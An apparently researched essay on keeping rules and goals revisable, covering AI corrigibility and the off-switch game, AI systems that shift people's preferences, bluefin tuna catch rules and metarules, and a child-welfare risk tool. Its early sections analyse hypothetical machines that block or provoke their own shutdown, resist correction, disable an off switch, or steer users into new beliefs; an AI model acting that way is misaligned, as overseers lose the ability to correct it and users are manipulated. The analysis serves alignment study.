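Soares and colleagues call a machine corrigible if it tolerates, and preferably assists, people's attempts to alter it or switch it off. It must also not deceive or manipulate them, and it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. Any new machines it builds must be corrigible too. Some AI companies now include accepting shutdown in their codes for models, but finding an objective that produces this behavior is harder than writing down the requirement.

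Soares and colleagues argue that a machine penalised for deception would still gain from misleading people, so it would search for methods that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They would rather have a machine with no reason to search for such methods.

They studied a simpler version of the problem, in which people can press a shutdown button. A satisfactory objective would have to meet five requirements:

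1. The machine shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds only machines that obey shutdown commands as well.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Simply adding a reward for shutting down doesn't work. Suppose a machine gets a reward of 10 for normal operation and 4 for shutting down on command, and people will press the shutdown button half the time. Its expected reward is 7. If it can block the button by giving up 1 unit of reward, its expected reward rises to 9, so it has an incentive to block it. Raising the shutdown reward to 16 reverses the problem. The machine's expected reward is now 13 if it doesn't interfere, but 15 if it gives up 1 unit to provoke people into pressing the button, perhaps by behaving badly.

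Setting the reward at exactly 10 removes both incentives, but the value of normal operation changes as the machine works. A method called utility indifference continually adjusts the reward so that the machine's expected reward is the same whether it shuts down or carries on. Soares and colleagues proved that such a machine would not give up any reward to change the probability of a press in the simple ways described above. They also found two serious faults in the method.

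The first fault is that an indifferent machine has no incentive to make other machines respond to a shutdown command. If it writes the control software for a construction site, it won't accept even the smallest inconvenience to make the heavy machinery shut down on command, because the adjustment fully compensates for any loss it causes in the event of a shutdown.

The other fault is that the adjustment can reward the machine for arranging when the button is pressed. Suppose the machine gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The machine could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Because it would then carry on only after heads, carrying on would be worth 10, and the adjustment would give it the same 10 after tails. Building the arm therefore looks twice as good as watching, although the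 arm has no effect on the coin.

Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that no proposal met all five requirements. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) described a safety layer that counteracts an agent's incentive to resist changes by authorised people, and proved that it works in a detailed model of such agents. This is progress, but the proof applies to an actual machine only as far as the machine resembles the model.

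Interest in the problem has continued, partly because making a system corrigible seems to require less of designers than fully specifying human values. Nayebi (2026) restates the five requirements and describes corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" target. This makes it well suited to cases where a system's goals may change, because people don't yet know what they will want.

### The off-switch game

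Another approach is to make the machine uncertain about its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a machine that tries to do what a person wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the machine estimates a 60% chance that an action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10.

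- If it acts at once, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it defers to a person who never makes mistakes, it can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm.

Deferring beats the next-best option by 4, even though the machine estimates that its action is probably good. The person's choice whether to use the off switch gives the machine information about its own goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a faultless person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

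People do make mistakes, though. Say the person makes the wrong decision at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Good actions then go ahead with probability 1 − e and bad ones with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

This is better than acting at once only if e is below 40%. If the person decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth 1, and the machine does better by ignoring the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car whose only passenger is a small child. The child could hardly tell whether something was wrong with the driving, so the car shouldn't offer an off switch.

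In the original off-switch game calculations, the person errs mostly when little is at stake, which is a more favourable assumption about human judgement than a constant error rate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

### When the machine becomes certain

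The main objection is that the incentive to defer disappears as the machine becomes more certain. This is easy to see by changing the 60% in the example:

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
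| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

When the possible gains and losses are equal, deferring to a person is worthwhile only while the person is less likely to be wrong than the machine. A machine that has learned a lot about people may therefore stop deferring to them, which is harmless only if what it has learned is right.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that designers must represent uncertainty accurately. An overconfident machine will be hard to correct. Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because an underconfident machine does less useful work, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

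A well-calibrated machine also has more reason to defer when the possible harm is larger. If a bad action does 100 units of harm instead of 10, a machine that is 99% confident should defer to anyone who errs less than about 9% of the time, up from 1%. The case for deferring is therefore stronger when a fish stock might never recover than when only a single season's catch is at risk.

People's preferences can change, so a machine that allows for this never has grounds for permanent certainty about what they want, which gives it another reason to defer to them. Suppose a machine is 99% sure that people want an action today, and that there is a 5% chance each year that they will change their minds. After three years without checking, its confidence should fall to about 85%, and it should defer to a person who is wrong up to 15% of the time.

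All these replies depend on the machine having the right method for learning what people want. Soares and colleagues had already raised this problem by imagining a machine that tries to maximise people's internal satisfaction, while its programmers assume they can always correct it by telling it they are unhappy. The machine is uncertain about the facts but not about the formula that turns them into a goal, so it would investigate whether opiates or stimulants make people more satisfied and would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them.

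The off-switch game also leaves out sources of information other than the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with such sources might disable the switch, gather the information it needs, and then decide for itself. Uncertainty makes a machine more likely to accept correction in some circumstances, but it doesn't replace people's ability to change the machine from outside.

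### Systems that shape what people want

The off-switch game assumes that the person's preferences are fixed and hidden from the machine. If the machine can influence those preferences, an instruction to follow them is no longer clear. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by letting the person's way of scoring outcomes change over time, partly in response to what the machine does.

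In the main example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes this at first and scores it at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores each further showing at +100. If the system maximises Bob's total satisfaction as he feels it at each moment, the total is zero after two steps and positive from the third. The system will therefore convert him, although the original Bob never wanted it to.

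The same could happen with an environmental rule. If a system sets catch limits, decides which survey results to publicise and scores itself by public satisfaction, it could improve its score by getting people to care less about seabirds. Collingridge's hedging circle in energy planning worked similarly, since the extra supply helped create the demand that seemed to justify it.

Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for a simple class of cases, in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after switching. If influencing the person makes their long-run average satisfaction higher than it could be otherwise, a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to influence them. Short planning horizons aren't a complete solution, because some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets more clicks today but loses readers'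 trust later, and a system with a short planning horizon doesn't account for the later loss.

Judging everything by a person's original preferences has its own problems. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would try to keep him one. If he happened to change his mind, it would try to change it back. Periodic retraining might not help, because Bob would repeat the preferences that the system had maintained. Scheduled reviews may have the same problem, finding that everyone is content with a rule partly because the rule has shaped what they expect.

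Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found a weakness in each:

| What the system aims for | Main weakness |
| --- | --- |
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the person's preferences at that moment | Often rewards changing the person |
| The best outcome by the person's final preferences | Ignores objections the person had earlier |
| The best outcome by the person's first preferences | Can lock in old preferences |
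| The best outcome by the preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences further |
| Satisfaction at each moment, with no effect on how preferences develop | May allow little beyond doing nothing |
| Satisfaction at the next moment only | Still allows some harmful influence, and limits what the system can do |
| The best outcome by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
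| Only changes that every possible set of preferences rates at least as well as inaction | Sometimes allows nothing but inaction |

The last option is the most cautious, but unanimity can be hard to reach. The menhaden board passed its cut by 11 votes to 7, so the cut would have failed a similar test among the board's own members. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a straightforward solution, but they are cautiously optimistic because people often manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of whose preferences should count.

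Recent work has tried to limit a system's influence on people's preferences or allow for it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a budget for the total shift in someone's preferences and a limit on each step, with the shift measured against how those preferences would have developed under a baseline policy. This is less strict than forbidding influence and would leave some room for a system meant to educate people. But someone still has to choose the baseline and the size of the budget, and a cap on the amount of influence restricts good and bad influence alike.

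*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values and pulls the user towards that estimate. Because the estimate is based on the past, the assistant can make people slower to adapt when circumstances change.

A small calculation with their equations, leaving out social influence and random variation, shows the effect. If the best values for the circumstances jump from 0 to 1 and a user alone closes a fifth of the remaining gap at each step, the user covers 67% of the distance in five steps. The user covers only 29% if, at each step, an assistant also pulls them 60% of the way toward its estimate of their values and moves that estimate just 10% of the way toward their current values.

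Users may not notice the problem. In the model, people rely on an assistant more when it agrees with them, so a user can keep relying on an assistant while both fall behind. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that a fixed strength of alignment risks locking in old values, and that a more adaptive approach may reduce the risk. They assume that some set of values best fits the circumstances. That is reasonable for studying how groups coordinate, but it leaves out much of what people argue about when they change a rule's goals.

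McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 articles and defined value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines. By that definition, designers can't finish aligning a system before it goes into use.

### Whose change of mind should count

The off-switch game has one person and one switch, whereas a fishery involves crews, processors, birdwatchers and a board, who disagree with one another. The error rate e makes sense only if there is a standard for what counts as a mistake. After an 11–7 vote, the seven members who lost may think the decision was wrong, and we can't tell from the mathematics whether they are right.

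People who share a value can still disagree about a decision. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) describe a factory that pollutes a region but brings it jobs. People can defend or oppose the factory by appealing to the same value, the good of the community. Tzeng and Dignum argue that AI systems should adapt as values change, for example as people become more concerned about sustainability, but they list whose values to prioritise as an open question.

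Machen and Pearce (2025), in *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance*, treat this as a question about democracy. They argue that the weights inside a model are political choices, and that presenting one solution as optimal can remove alternatives before anyone has debated them. A model may also leave out things that are hard to measure. For instance, a farming system that optimises for yields and carbon could displace inherited knowledge of the land that served wider ecological purposes.

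They propose four principles. Agencies should develop AI for specific domains and treat it as one source of knowledge among many. Experts and the public should debate its findings and recognise opposing views as legitimate. Both groups should also have more say in decisions inside the system, so that they can challenge values that have become "baked in". Finally, agencies should value knowledge that is hard to quantify.

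In the toy fishery, the third principle would mean publishing the proposed weight on seabirds and letting crews and conservationists argue about it before the managers set it. Machen and Pearce mention a case where the argument came too late. In 2020 the British government cancelled school-leavers' exams and used a predictive model to calculate their grades instead. Students protested in the streets, and the government reversed its decision.

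Machen and Pearce mostly anticipate problems from what happened in other fields, so their article is weak evidence of how often AI narrows climate policy in practice. Their principles also include no rule for who should prevail when debate fails to produce agreement. They left this out partly on purpose, because they regard conflict as unavoidable. But wider participation takes time, and well-funded groups can usually attend more meetings than others, so an agency still needs a decision procedure that the losing side can accept.

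Carroll and colleagues' results raise a further problem, which debate alone doesn't solve. If a system has influenced what people want, it may have partly caused their change of mind, but ignoring every such change would lock in the old goal. An agency can at least make sure that the people who decide on a new goal have sources of information other than the system. For example, before a board votes on the weight for seabirds, it could hear from people who count the birds themselves.

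## Simulation: testing a catch rule and deciding when it no longer applies

An agency that sets its revision procedure in advance still needs a way to tell when a rule no longer fits the conditions. Fisheries scientists partly solve this by testing a catch rule on simulated fish stocks before anyone uses it and recording the range of conditions they tested. If later data fall outside that range, managers have a reason to review the rule.

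Scientists refer to simulation testing of a catch rule as "management strategy evaluation," and a rule that managers adopt after such tests is a "management procedure." The fisheries scientist Doug Butterworth credits the International Whaling Commission with pioneering the approach.

### Testing a rule before use

The work usually goes like this:

1. Scientists build a set of computer models of the stock, known as operating models. Each model makes different assumptions about matters such as how many young fish survive and how much catch goes unreported.
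2. For each simulated year, the computer generates the survey results and catch records that such a stock might produce, including errors. The candidate rule receives only these data, never the true size of the stock.
3. The rule sets a limit, simulated boats take their catch, and the stock grows or shrinks. The computer repeats this for decades.
4. Scientists run every candidate rule on every model and score the results against goals that managers have agreed.
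5. Managers adopt one rule, and the scientists keep the range of data that the simulations produced.

Suppose nobody knows whether the toy fishery's stock replaces 10% or 6% of its weight each year. If surveys are exact and the water can support at most 1,000 tonnes of fish, two candidate rules without a floor would perform as follows over 30 years:

| Simulated stock | Take 10% a year | Take 6% a year |
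| --- | --- | --- |
| Replaces 10% a year | 3,000 tonnes caught; 1,000 left | 1,800 tonnes caught; 1,000 left |
| Replaces 6% a year | About 1,765 tonnes caught; about 294 left | 1,800 tonnes caught; 1,000 left |

If both stocks are equally likely, the 10% rule has the higher average catch. But if the managers also want at least an 85% chance that the stock never falls below 400 tonnes, they have to reject this rule unless they think slow growth is quite unlikely. The choice of rule therefore depends on their goals as well as the simulation results.

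Real evaluations are much larger. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas, or ICCAT (2023), scored its bluefin tuna rule on 48 operating models with 48 runs of each, for a total of 2,304 simulated 30-year futures. It wanted at least a 60% chance that each stock would be neither overfished nor undergoing overfishing. It also wanted high catches, stable catch limits, and at most a 15% chance of either stock falling below a danger level.

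### Southern bluefin tuna

The longest test of this approach on an international tuna stock has been on southern bluefin, a valuable fish that migrates between oceans and is sold mostly for sashimi in Japan. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) sets a global catch limit, which its members divide among themselves. The members struggled for almost a decade to agree on that limit, according to *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna* (Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues, 2010).

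CCSBT attributes the breakdown to great uncertainty about the stock and conflicting views on how to resolve it. Members also had rival assessment methods and no agreed way of turning scientific advice into a catch limit. CCSBT began work on a management procedure in 2002, but *Salvaged pearls* (2008) describes the first attempt as "floundering". The scientific committee agreed on a rule in 2005. Reviews of Japanese market data and Australian tuna farms then raised the question of whether fleets had caught more than they reported, which put the historical data in doubt.

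The scientists eventually put the range of plausible views about the stock into a shared set of operating models and looked for a catch rule that worked acceptably across them. Members could then agree on how the catch limit should respond to new data without settling their disagreement about how many fish there were.

In 2011 the commission adopted the Bali Procedure, which adjusted the limit every three years. *A scientific alternative to moratoria for rebuilding depleted international tuna stocks* (Hillary, Preece and colleagues, 2016) describes it as the first comprehensively evaluated procedure for an internationally managed tuna stock. The procedure's two inputs were the catch rates of Japanese longline boats and an aerial survey of young fish.

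CCSBT estimates that the stock rose from about 5% of its original spawning biomass in 2010 to about 20% in 2020. The commission's scientists now use a different measure, which gives more weight to older fish because they reproduce more successfully. On that measure, the low point was 10% in 2009, so the stock grew somewhere between twofold and fourfold. Nobody can say how much of this growth the rule caused, because there was no similar stock without a rule to compare it with.

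The aerial survey ended in 2017, which left the Bali Procedure without one of its two inputs. *Adaptive management for southern bluefin tuna* (Takahashi, Tsuda and Itoh, 2025) describes how the commission developed a replacement, the Cape Town Procedure, by 2019. It revised the whole rule, with new data, a new formula and a higher target. The Bali Procedure aimed for a 70% chance of reaching 20% of the original stock by 2035. The Cape Town Procedure keeps that aim and adds a 50% chance of reaching 30% by the same date.

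The new procedure uses gene tagging to estimate the number of young fish. Scientists take a tiny tissue sample from live two-year-olds and release them. A year later they sample the catch of three-year-olds and look for matching DNA. In 2017 they tagged 6,480 fish and later found 67 matches among 11,932 samples, so they estimated the number of two-year-olds at 6,480 × 11,932 / 67, or about 1.15 million. The typical error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of matches, so it was 12% for 2017 and 22% for the year before, when there were only 20 matches.

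The second input also comes from DNA. By counting parents, offspring and half-siblings among the samples, scientists can estimate how many adults there are. Japanese longline catch rates remain as the third. The procedure combines them as

new limit = old limit × (1 + catch-rate term + adult term) × juvenile multiplier.

The juvenile multiplier is 1 when the recent average is between 1 million and 2.6 million two-year-olds. An average of 0.8 million makes the multiplier 0.8 to the power 1.5, which by itself would cut the limit by 28%. An average of 3 million would raise the limit by less than 4%. The formula therefore responds much more strongly to low numbers of young fish than to high numbers.

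But the procedure also restricts any change in the limit to 3,000 tonnes. A 28% cut to the 2026 limit of 20,647 tonnes would be about 5,900 tonnes, so the restriction would roughly halve it. This steadiness helps the fleets plan, but in a collapse the rule might respond too slowly, and people would have to intervene.

### Rules for departing from the rule

CCSBT has a separate set of conventions for such interventions, which it calls metarules. It adopted the first version together with the Bali Procedure in its *Resolution on the Adoption of a Management Procedure*. Under CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure*, scientists carry out checks on three timescales:

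- Every year, they look for "exceptional circumstances", meaning conditions so different from those in the tests that applying the rule's limit may be very risky or inappropriate.
- Every three years, they carry out a full stock assessment.
- Every six years, they review the procedure's performance and decide whether a new one is needed.

Members use the assessment to see whether the stock is rebuilding. The rule calculates the catch limit from three inputs, which do not include the assessment. This separation matters because arguments over assessments had blocked agreement before 2011. The three-year and six-year checks also fall in years when the rule does not produce a new limit, so scientists are less likely to judge the rule by whether people like the latest one.

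An input counts as a possible exception if it falls outside the range that contained 95% of the simulated values. Missing data that prevent the calculation also count, as does new knowledge that would appreciably change the operating models. Catches above the recommended limit also need to be examined.

A single reading outside the 95% range is weak evidence that the operating models are wrong, because about one reading in twenty will fall outside even if they are right. With two annual data series over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, if the readings are independent. So it makes sense that an alarm starts an investigation instead of automatically changing the limit. Scientists first judge how severe the exception is, and may recommend collecting more data or reviewing the procedure early while leaving the limit unchanged.

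The metarules explicitly exclude "tinkering", or small adjustments to the rule's output. One good reason is that the simulations tested the rule without such adjustments, so their results wouldn't apply to a rule whose output people adjusted every year. Another is that if members could ask for 2% more whenever they disliked the result, they would be back to negotiating the limit, as Kydland and Prescott's argument for commitment would predict.

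If scientists find that the limit is dangerously high, the rule's output should serve as an upper bound, and the limit should change by at least a percentage that depends on the severity of the problem. For example, if the rule gives 20,647 tonnes and an urgent new assessment supports a minimum cut of 15%, the limit could be no higher than about 17,550 tonnes. If the limit is dangerously low, the rule's output could serve as a lower bound instead. With these constraints, members can't use evidence of a collapse to argue for a higher limit, and any departure from the rule has to be large enough to be worth making. The commission still makes the final decision.

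Such a departure is an override, while replacing an input or the whole procedure is a revision. The metarules allow two to three years to develop a new procedure. The old one stays in use during that time unless exceptional circumstances prevent it.

### What the annual checks led to

In 2012 the aerial survey gave a very low reading, at the edge of the range covered in the tests. Scientists considered other evidence about young fish and noted that the Bali Procedure had worked in simulations with low numbers of them. They recommended leaving the catch limit unchanged and doing more analysis the following year. The later recovery suggests the decision was reasonable.

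By 2017 the surprises were mostly favourable. Preece, Davies and Hillary (2017), in *Meta-rules and exceptional circumstances considerations*, found an 88% chance of reaching the 20% target by 2035, compared with the 70% the procedure was designed to achieve. Two very high aerial readings, in 2014 and 2016, were a major reason for the higher figure. Leaving out the 2016 reading reduced it to 74%. They again recommended no action on the limit.

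Unreported fishing was a more worrying exception. The simulations for the Bali Procedure had assumed that nobody caught more than the limit. But members' reported catches exceeded it by 477 tonnes in 2013 and 324 tonnes in 2014, and in 2016 inspectors seized 103 tonnes of undeclared tuna from a single vessel. From 2014 to 2016 the scientific committee agreed that the extra catches would be exceptional circumstances if they were real. It asked for better data and left the limit unchanged. The commission then broadened the definition of catches that members must count, and the tests for the Cape Town Procedure allowed for up to 2,000 tonnes of unreported catch a year.

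A less obvious fault appeared in the Japanese catch rates. The 2018 figure was extremely high, and *Meta-rules* (Preece, Davies and Hillary, 2020) traced it to the statistical model that fills gaps in the data. The model had predicted high catch rates in areas where nobody had fished. Scientists had an interim series without this problem, but they still ran the rule on the faulty series in 2020 because they had tested the rule with that series.

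They had checked that this would do little harm. The catch-rate term was between its thresholds, so it had no effect on the limit that year, and the rule had performed acceptably in tests that left out the 2018 figure. The interim series would have given a slightly higher limit. In 2022, after further simulations, the commission adopted a new catch-rate series, a correction made through the metarules.

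The correction did not solve the problem for good. The Japanese fleet has continued to fish in fewer places, so the statistical model has to fill more gaps with less data. Preece, Davies and Hillary (2025) reported in *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances* that the new series had also produced high predictions for unfished areas in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its latest value was the highest since the series began in 1969 and lay at the edge of the 95% range. Boats keeping or targeting more small fish may also have raised it.

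The reading mattered this time because the catch rates were the main reason for a large increase in the limit. The recommended limit under the rule was 23,647 tonnes a year for 2027–2029, 3,000 tonnes more than before and the largest increase the rule allows.

The commission had also cut funding for gene tagging and changed how the rule uses the results. Preece and colleagues considered this an exceptional circumstance with a high impact, since nobody had tested the rule with the reduced programme. If the changes continued, they wanted a new, fully tested procedure. The scientific committee agreed that the changes were exceptional but kept its advice on the limit, according to CCSBT's *Chairman’s report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025). It strongly recommended restoring the programme. If that didn't happen, the committee would have to test the rule under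 the changes, which would be difficult in 2026 because its new software wasn't ready.

In 2026 the committee found that the 2025 catch rate was also high enough to be exceptional. CCSBT nevertheless confirmed the limit of 23,647 tonnes. A new assessment estimated the stock at 28% of its original reproductive output, with a range of 21% to 37%, and projected that it would reach the 30% target by 2028 instead of 2035.

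None of these exceptions led to an override of the limit. That could mean the procedures are robust, or that the scientists and the commission are reluctant to depart from them. The steady recovery favours the first explanation, but there has been no severe decline under either procedure, so nobody knows how members would behave if they had to accept a deep cut outside the formula.

In 2025 and 2026, the case for leaving the limit alone rested partly on rising catch rates as a sign of a healthy stock, even though the accuracy of those rates was in doubt. Gene tagging gave some independent support, since recent estimates of young fish were well above the rule's lower limit. Fishing mortality in the 2023 assessment was also less than half the level associated with the maximum sustainable yield. The increase is therefore probably safe for now, but it came as the commission was reducing its best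 independent check on young fish.

The performance review is due in 2027, the first year of the higher limit. If it finds a serious fault, the metarules are the only planned way to lower the limit before 2030.

### The Atlantic bluefin rule

ICCAT has made its arrangements for Atlantic bluefin more specific in several respects:

| | Southern bluefin | Atlantic bluefin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Gene tagging, close relatives, longline catch rates | Ten abundance indices, five for each management area |
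| Largest change in the limit | 3,000 tonnes up or down | 20% up or 35% down, with cuts capped at 10% in the first cycle |
| Missing data count as exceptional if | Scientists can't calculate a limit in the way they tested | Three indices are missing in one year, or two for at least two years running |
| Excess catch counts as exceptional if | Catches exceed the recommended limit and scientists judge this to be significant | Catches are at least 20% over the limit |
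| If members can't agree on a response | No default | 10% cut, if scientists have advised that a decline warrants action |
| Next performance review | 2027 | Completed by 2028, then every six years |

The default cut is the most important difference. If members deadlock, it cuts their catch by 10%, so those who oppose a reduction have a reason to negotiate instead of keeping the existing limit by refusing to agree. The cut may still be too small in a severe decline, and it depends on the scientists first agreeing that action is warranted.

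The clearer thresholds leave less room for argument, but catches 19% over the limit every year would not count as exceptional, even though the extra fishing could add up to serious harm. ICCAT acknowledges that smaller excesses can have the same bad consequences and wants other controls to prevent them.

ICCAT found no exceptional circumstances in its checks under the Atlantic protocol for 2023 and 2024. It reported that the procedure raised the catch limits for 2026–2028 by 13% in the west and 19.3% in the east. The eastern increase was almost the largest allowed. The 2028 review will cover whether to keep the rule, retune it, add new data or start again.

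Pacific bluefin will also have a calculated catch limit. Jiji Press reported in *Le quota de pêche du thon rouge du Pacifique va augmenter* that countries agreed to keep the method for calculating it unchanged for six years, but to review it every two years.

### Rules that a program learns

People wrote the formulas for these tuna rules and used simulation to test and tune them. In reinforcement learning, a program instead develops the rule by trying actions in a simulator, receiving a score after each one and gradually changing its behaviour to score higher. The resulting rule, called a policy, gives an action for each situation the program may observe.

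*Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) argues that a learning program could help where older methods force managers to oversimplify. On the Tallapoosa River in the United States, managers spent nearly a decade trying to balance hydropower, recreation and wildlife. Their formal method could handle only three states of the river and four patterns of water release. A learning program could consider many more, because it doesn't have to calculate the probability of every change from one state to another.

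Some evidence supported their optimism. Chapman and colleagues cite simulations in which learned policies showed promise for managing systems with unknown tipping points better than fixed rules of thumb. Outside ecology, a learned policy steered a high-altitude balloon over the Pacific for 39 days despite incomplete wind data.

But a policy can score well by exploiting details of its simulator. Chapman and colleagues warn that policies trained in a single environment rarely cope with even small departures from it, and may depend on trivial details such as the units of measurement or the length of a run. Training in many environments helps, as does using a second program to look for changes likely to make the policy fail. Both remedies resemble the tuna scientists' use of many operating models, but they work only for variations that the simulators can produce.

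A program can also be trained on historical records, but these show only the results of decisions people actually made. If managers never closed a fishery early, the program can't learn directly from their records what an early closure would have done.

Conditions that keep changing are especially difficult, and Chapman and colleagues don't expect reinforcement learning to handle them easily. They point out that conventional methods have the same problem, including US duck-hunting rules whose population models omit climate change. Part of the difficulty is a lack of information, which a better learning method can't supply. If the toy stock shrinks by 4% a year and each survey has a typical error of 20%, it takes eleven annual surveys before the downward trend is twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a trend seriously. By then the stock has lost a third of its weight.

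A program trained on examples in which such declines are common could act sooner, but it would also react to more false alarms. Additional data, such as water temperature, could improve its decisions if the relationship between temperature and growth holds. Simulations of the Pacific sardine rule have shown how a temperature link can make results worse if that relationship fails.

A program that keeps learning while in use would revise its own rule, but Chapman and colleagues ask how anyone could then oversee it properly. The policy a regulator approves in January may be different by June. Developers can instead freeze the policy after training, which fits most managers' preference for avoiding experiments when the stakes are high. A frozen policy can be checked in the same ways as a tuna rule, including through a record of its training conditions and a trigger for review. But its decisions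 may be much harder to explain. Anyone can work out why the Cape Town formula cuts a limit by 28%, whereas a fishing crew that wants to challenge a neural network's decision may get no comparable explanation.

### Conditions and goals outside the models

A simulated test covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include. CCSBT acknowledges in its metarules that nobody can be sure of listing every exceptional circumstance in advance. When poor fishing and COVID-19 stopped gene tagging in 2020, the rule could still be used because its designers had allowed for a missing year of data, but they had not allowed for the commission cutting the tagging programme's budget and changing how the rule used the data.

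The operating models can also be wrong. When scientists added a new kind of data, on close relatives among the fish, their estimates of how many older fish there had been changed substantially from those in the 2011 models. The Bali Procedure still worked well, probably because it responded to trends more than to absolute numbers. But comparing the old inputs with the old simulations might never have revealed the models' error, which fits Li and colleagues' result that a monitor can't distinguish situations that leave identical records.

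Scientists can widen the range of tests. A proposal before ICCAT (2026) would subject a procedure to increasing levels of simulated climate disturbance until it no longer performs acceptably. Managers would then know roughly how much disturbance the procedure can withstand, and could choose a more resilient one. This is more informative than a pass or fail, but the answer still depends on simulating the right sort of disturbance.

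Simulation can't determine whether the goals are right either. It can estimate how much catch members would give up by accepting a 5% risk of severe depletion instead of 15%, but they have to decide whether the extra safety is worth it. Some of these choices are hard to see because they are made through technical settings. The Atlantic rule weights its indices mainly by how reliable they are, but its designers tripled the weights of three western indices to avoid a steep drop in the catch limit during the 2030s, which reflects a preference for steadier catches.

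Other goals may be missing from the rule. Longline boats that catch southern bluefin can also kill seabirds, and in 2026 CCSBT agreed to treat thirteen seabird species as priorities for assessment. The Cape Town Procedure has no input for seabirds, so it would recommend the same tuna limit however many birds died. CCSBT is addressing seabird deaths through separate measures, which members have so far agreed to use only voluntarily in high-risk areas.

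The 2027 review will also raise a question of values about monitoring. CCSBT has asked its scientists to compare the costs and results of different options for collecting data, including smaller or less frequent surveys. Simulations can estimate how much more often the rule would go wrong with fewer tagged fish, but the members will have to decide how much they are willing to pay to avoid those extra errors.

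## Experiments: whether people catch errors and whether models adopt a changed rule

Tuna scientists check their catch rules for faults on a fixed schedule, using independent data. Many other rules get no such checks, and agencies rely on whoever receives the output to notice errors. Some newer rules are written instructions to a language model, so revising them works only if the model follows the new text. Researchers have tested both people and models in experiments, mostly outside working agencies.

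### A tool that showed wrong scores

In August 2016 Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave staff on its child-welfare hotline a computed risk score to help them decide which calls to investigate. The tool uses government records to estimate how likely the county is to place a child outside the home and how likely someone is to report the child again. It converts these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and shows staff the highest score for any child on the call. If a placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a mandatory investigation. Staff can close such a call only with a supervisor's approval.

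The county later discovered that a software fault had made some database queries return zeros instead of the true figures, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score. The fault created a natural experiment, which was useful because researchers could not ethically show false scores on purpose in real abuse cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the ones staff saw. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction.

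Staff investigated 66% of the calls that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at spotting danger that the tool had missed. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families offered services to more than half of those whose score had been too low and to 15% of the others, which suggests that staff had chosen well which calls to investigate.

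They did take the tool into account. After its introduction, the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, but the rate for calls whose correct score made investigation mandatory rose from 58% to 71%.

This is good evidence that people don't always follow a machine blindly. But staff still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled calls, and below the top of the scale they showed little sign of noticing scores that were too high. Such errors expose families to needless investigations. Also, a score was "wrong" only in the sense that it differed from what the model would have calculated with the right inputs, and even a correctly calculated score could have been wrong about the child.

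Staff's overrides of mandatory labels might have led someone to the software fault, but each override was weak evidence of it. Staff closed 34% of all calls labelled mandatory and 43% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, so mistaken labels were only about 1.26 times as common among the overridden labels as among all mandatory labels. If a fifth of all mandatory labels were wrong, about a quarter of the overridden ones would be. Staff also had other good reasons to close a call, such as a recent investigation of the same family. To find faults this way, an agency would have to record the reasons for overrides and look for patterns across many of them.

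De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the hotline helped staff catch errors. Staff heard the call themselves and could look up the original records, which still held the correct figures. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so people hired later might do worse. The tool displayed a score without its inputs. Showing the inputs might have exposed the false zeros or led staff to stop checking the original records. The study was retrospective, so it couldn't separate these influences.

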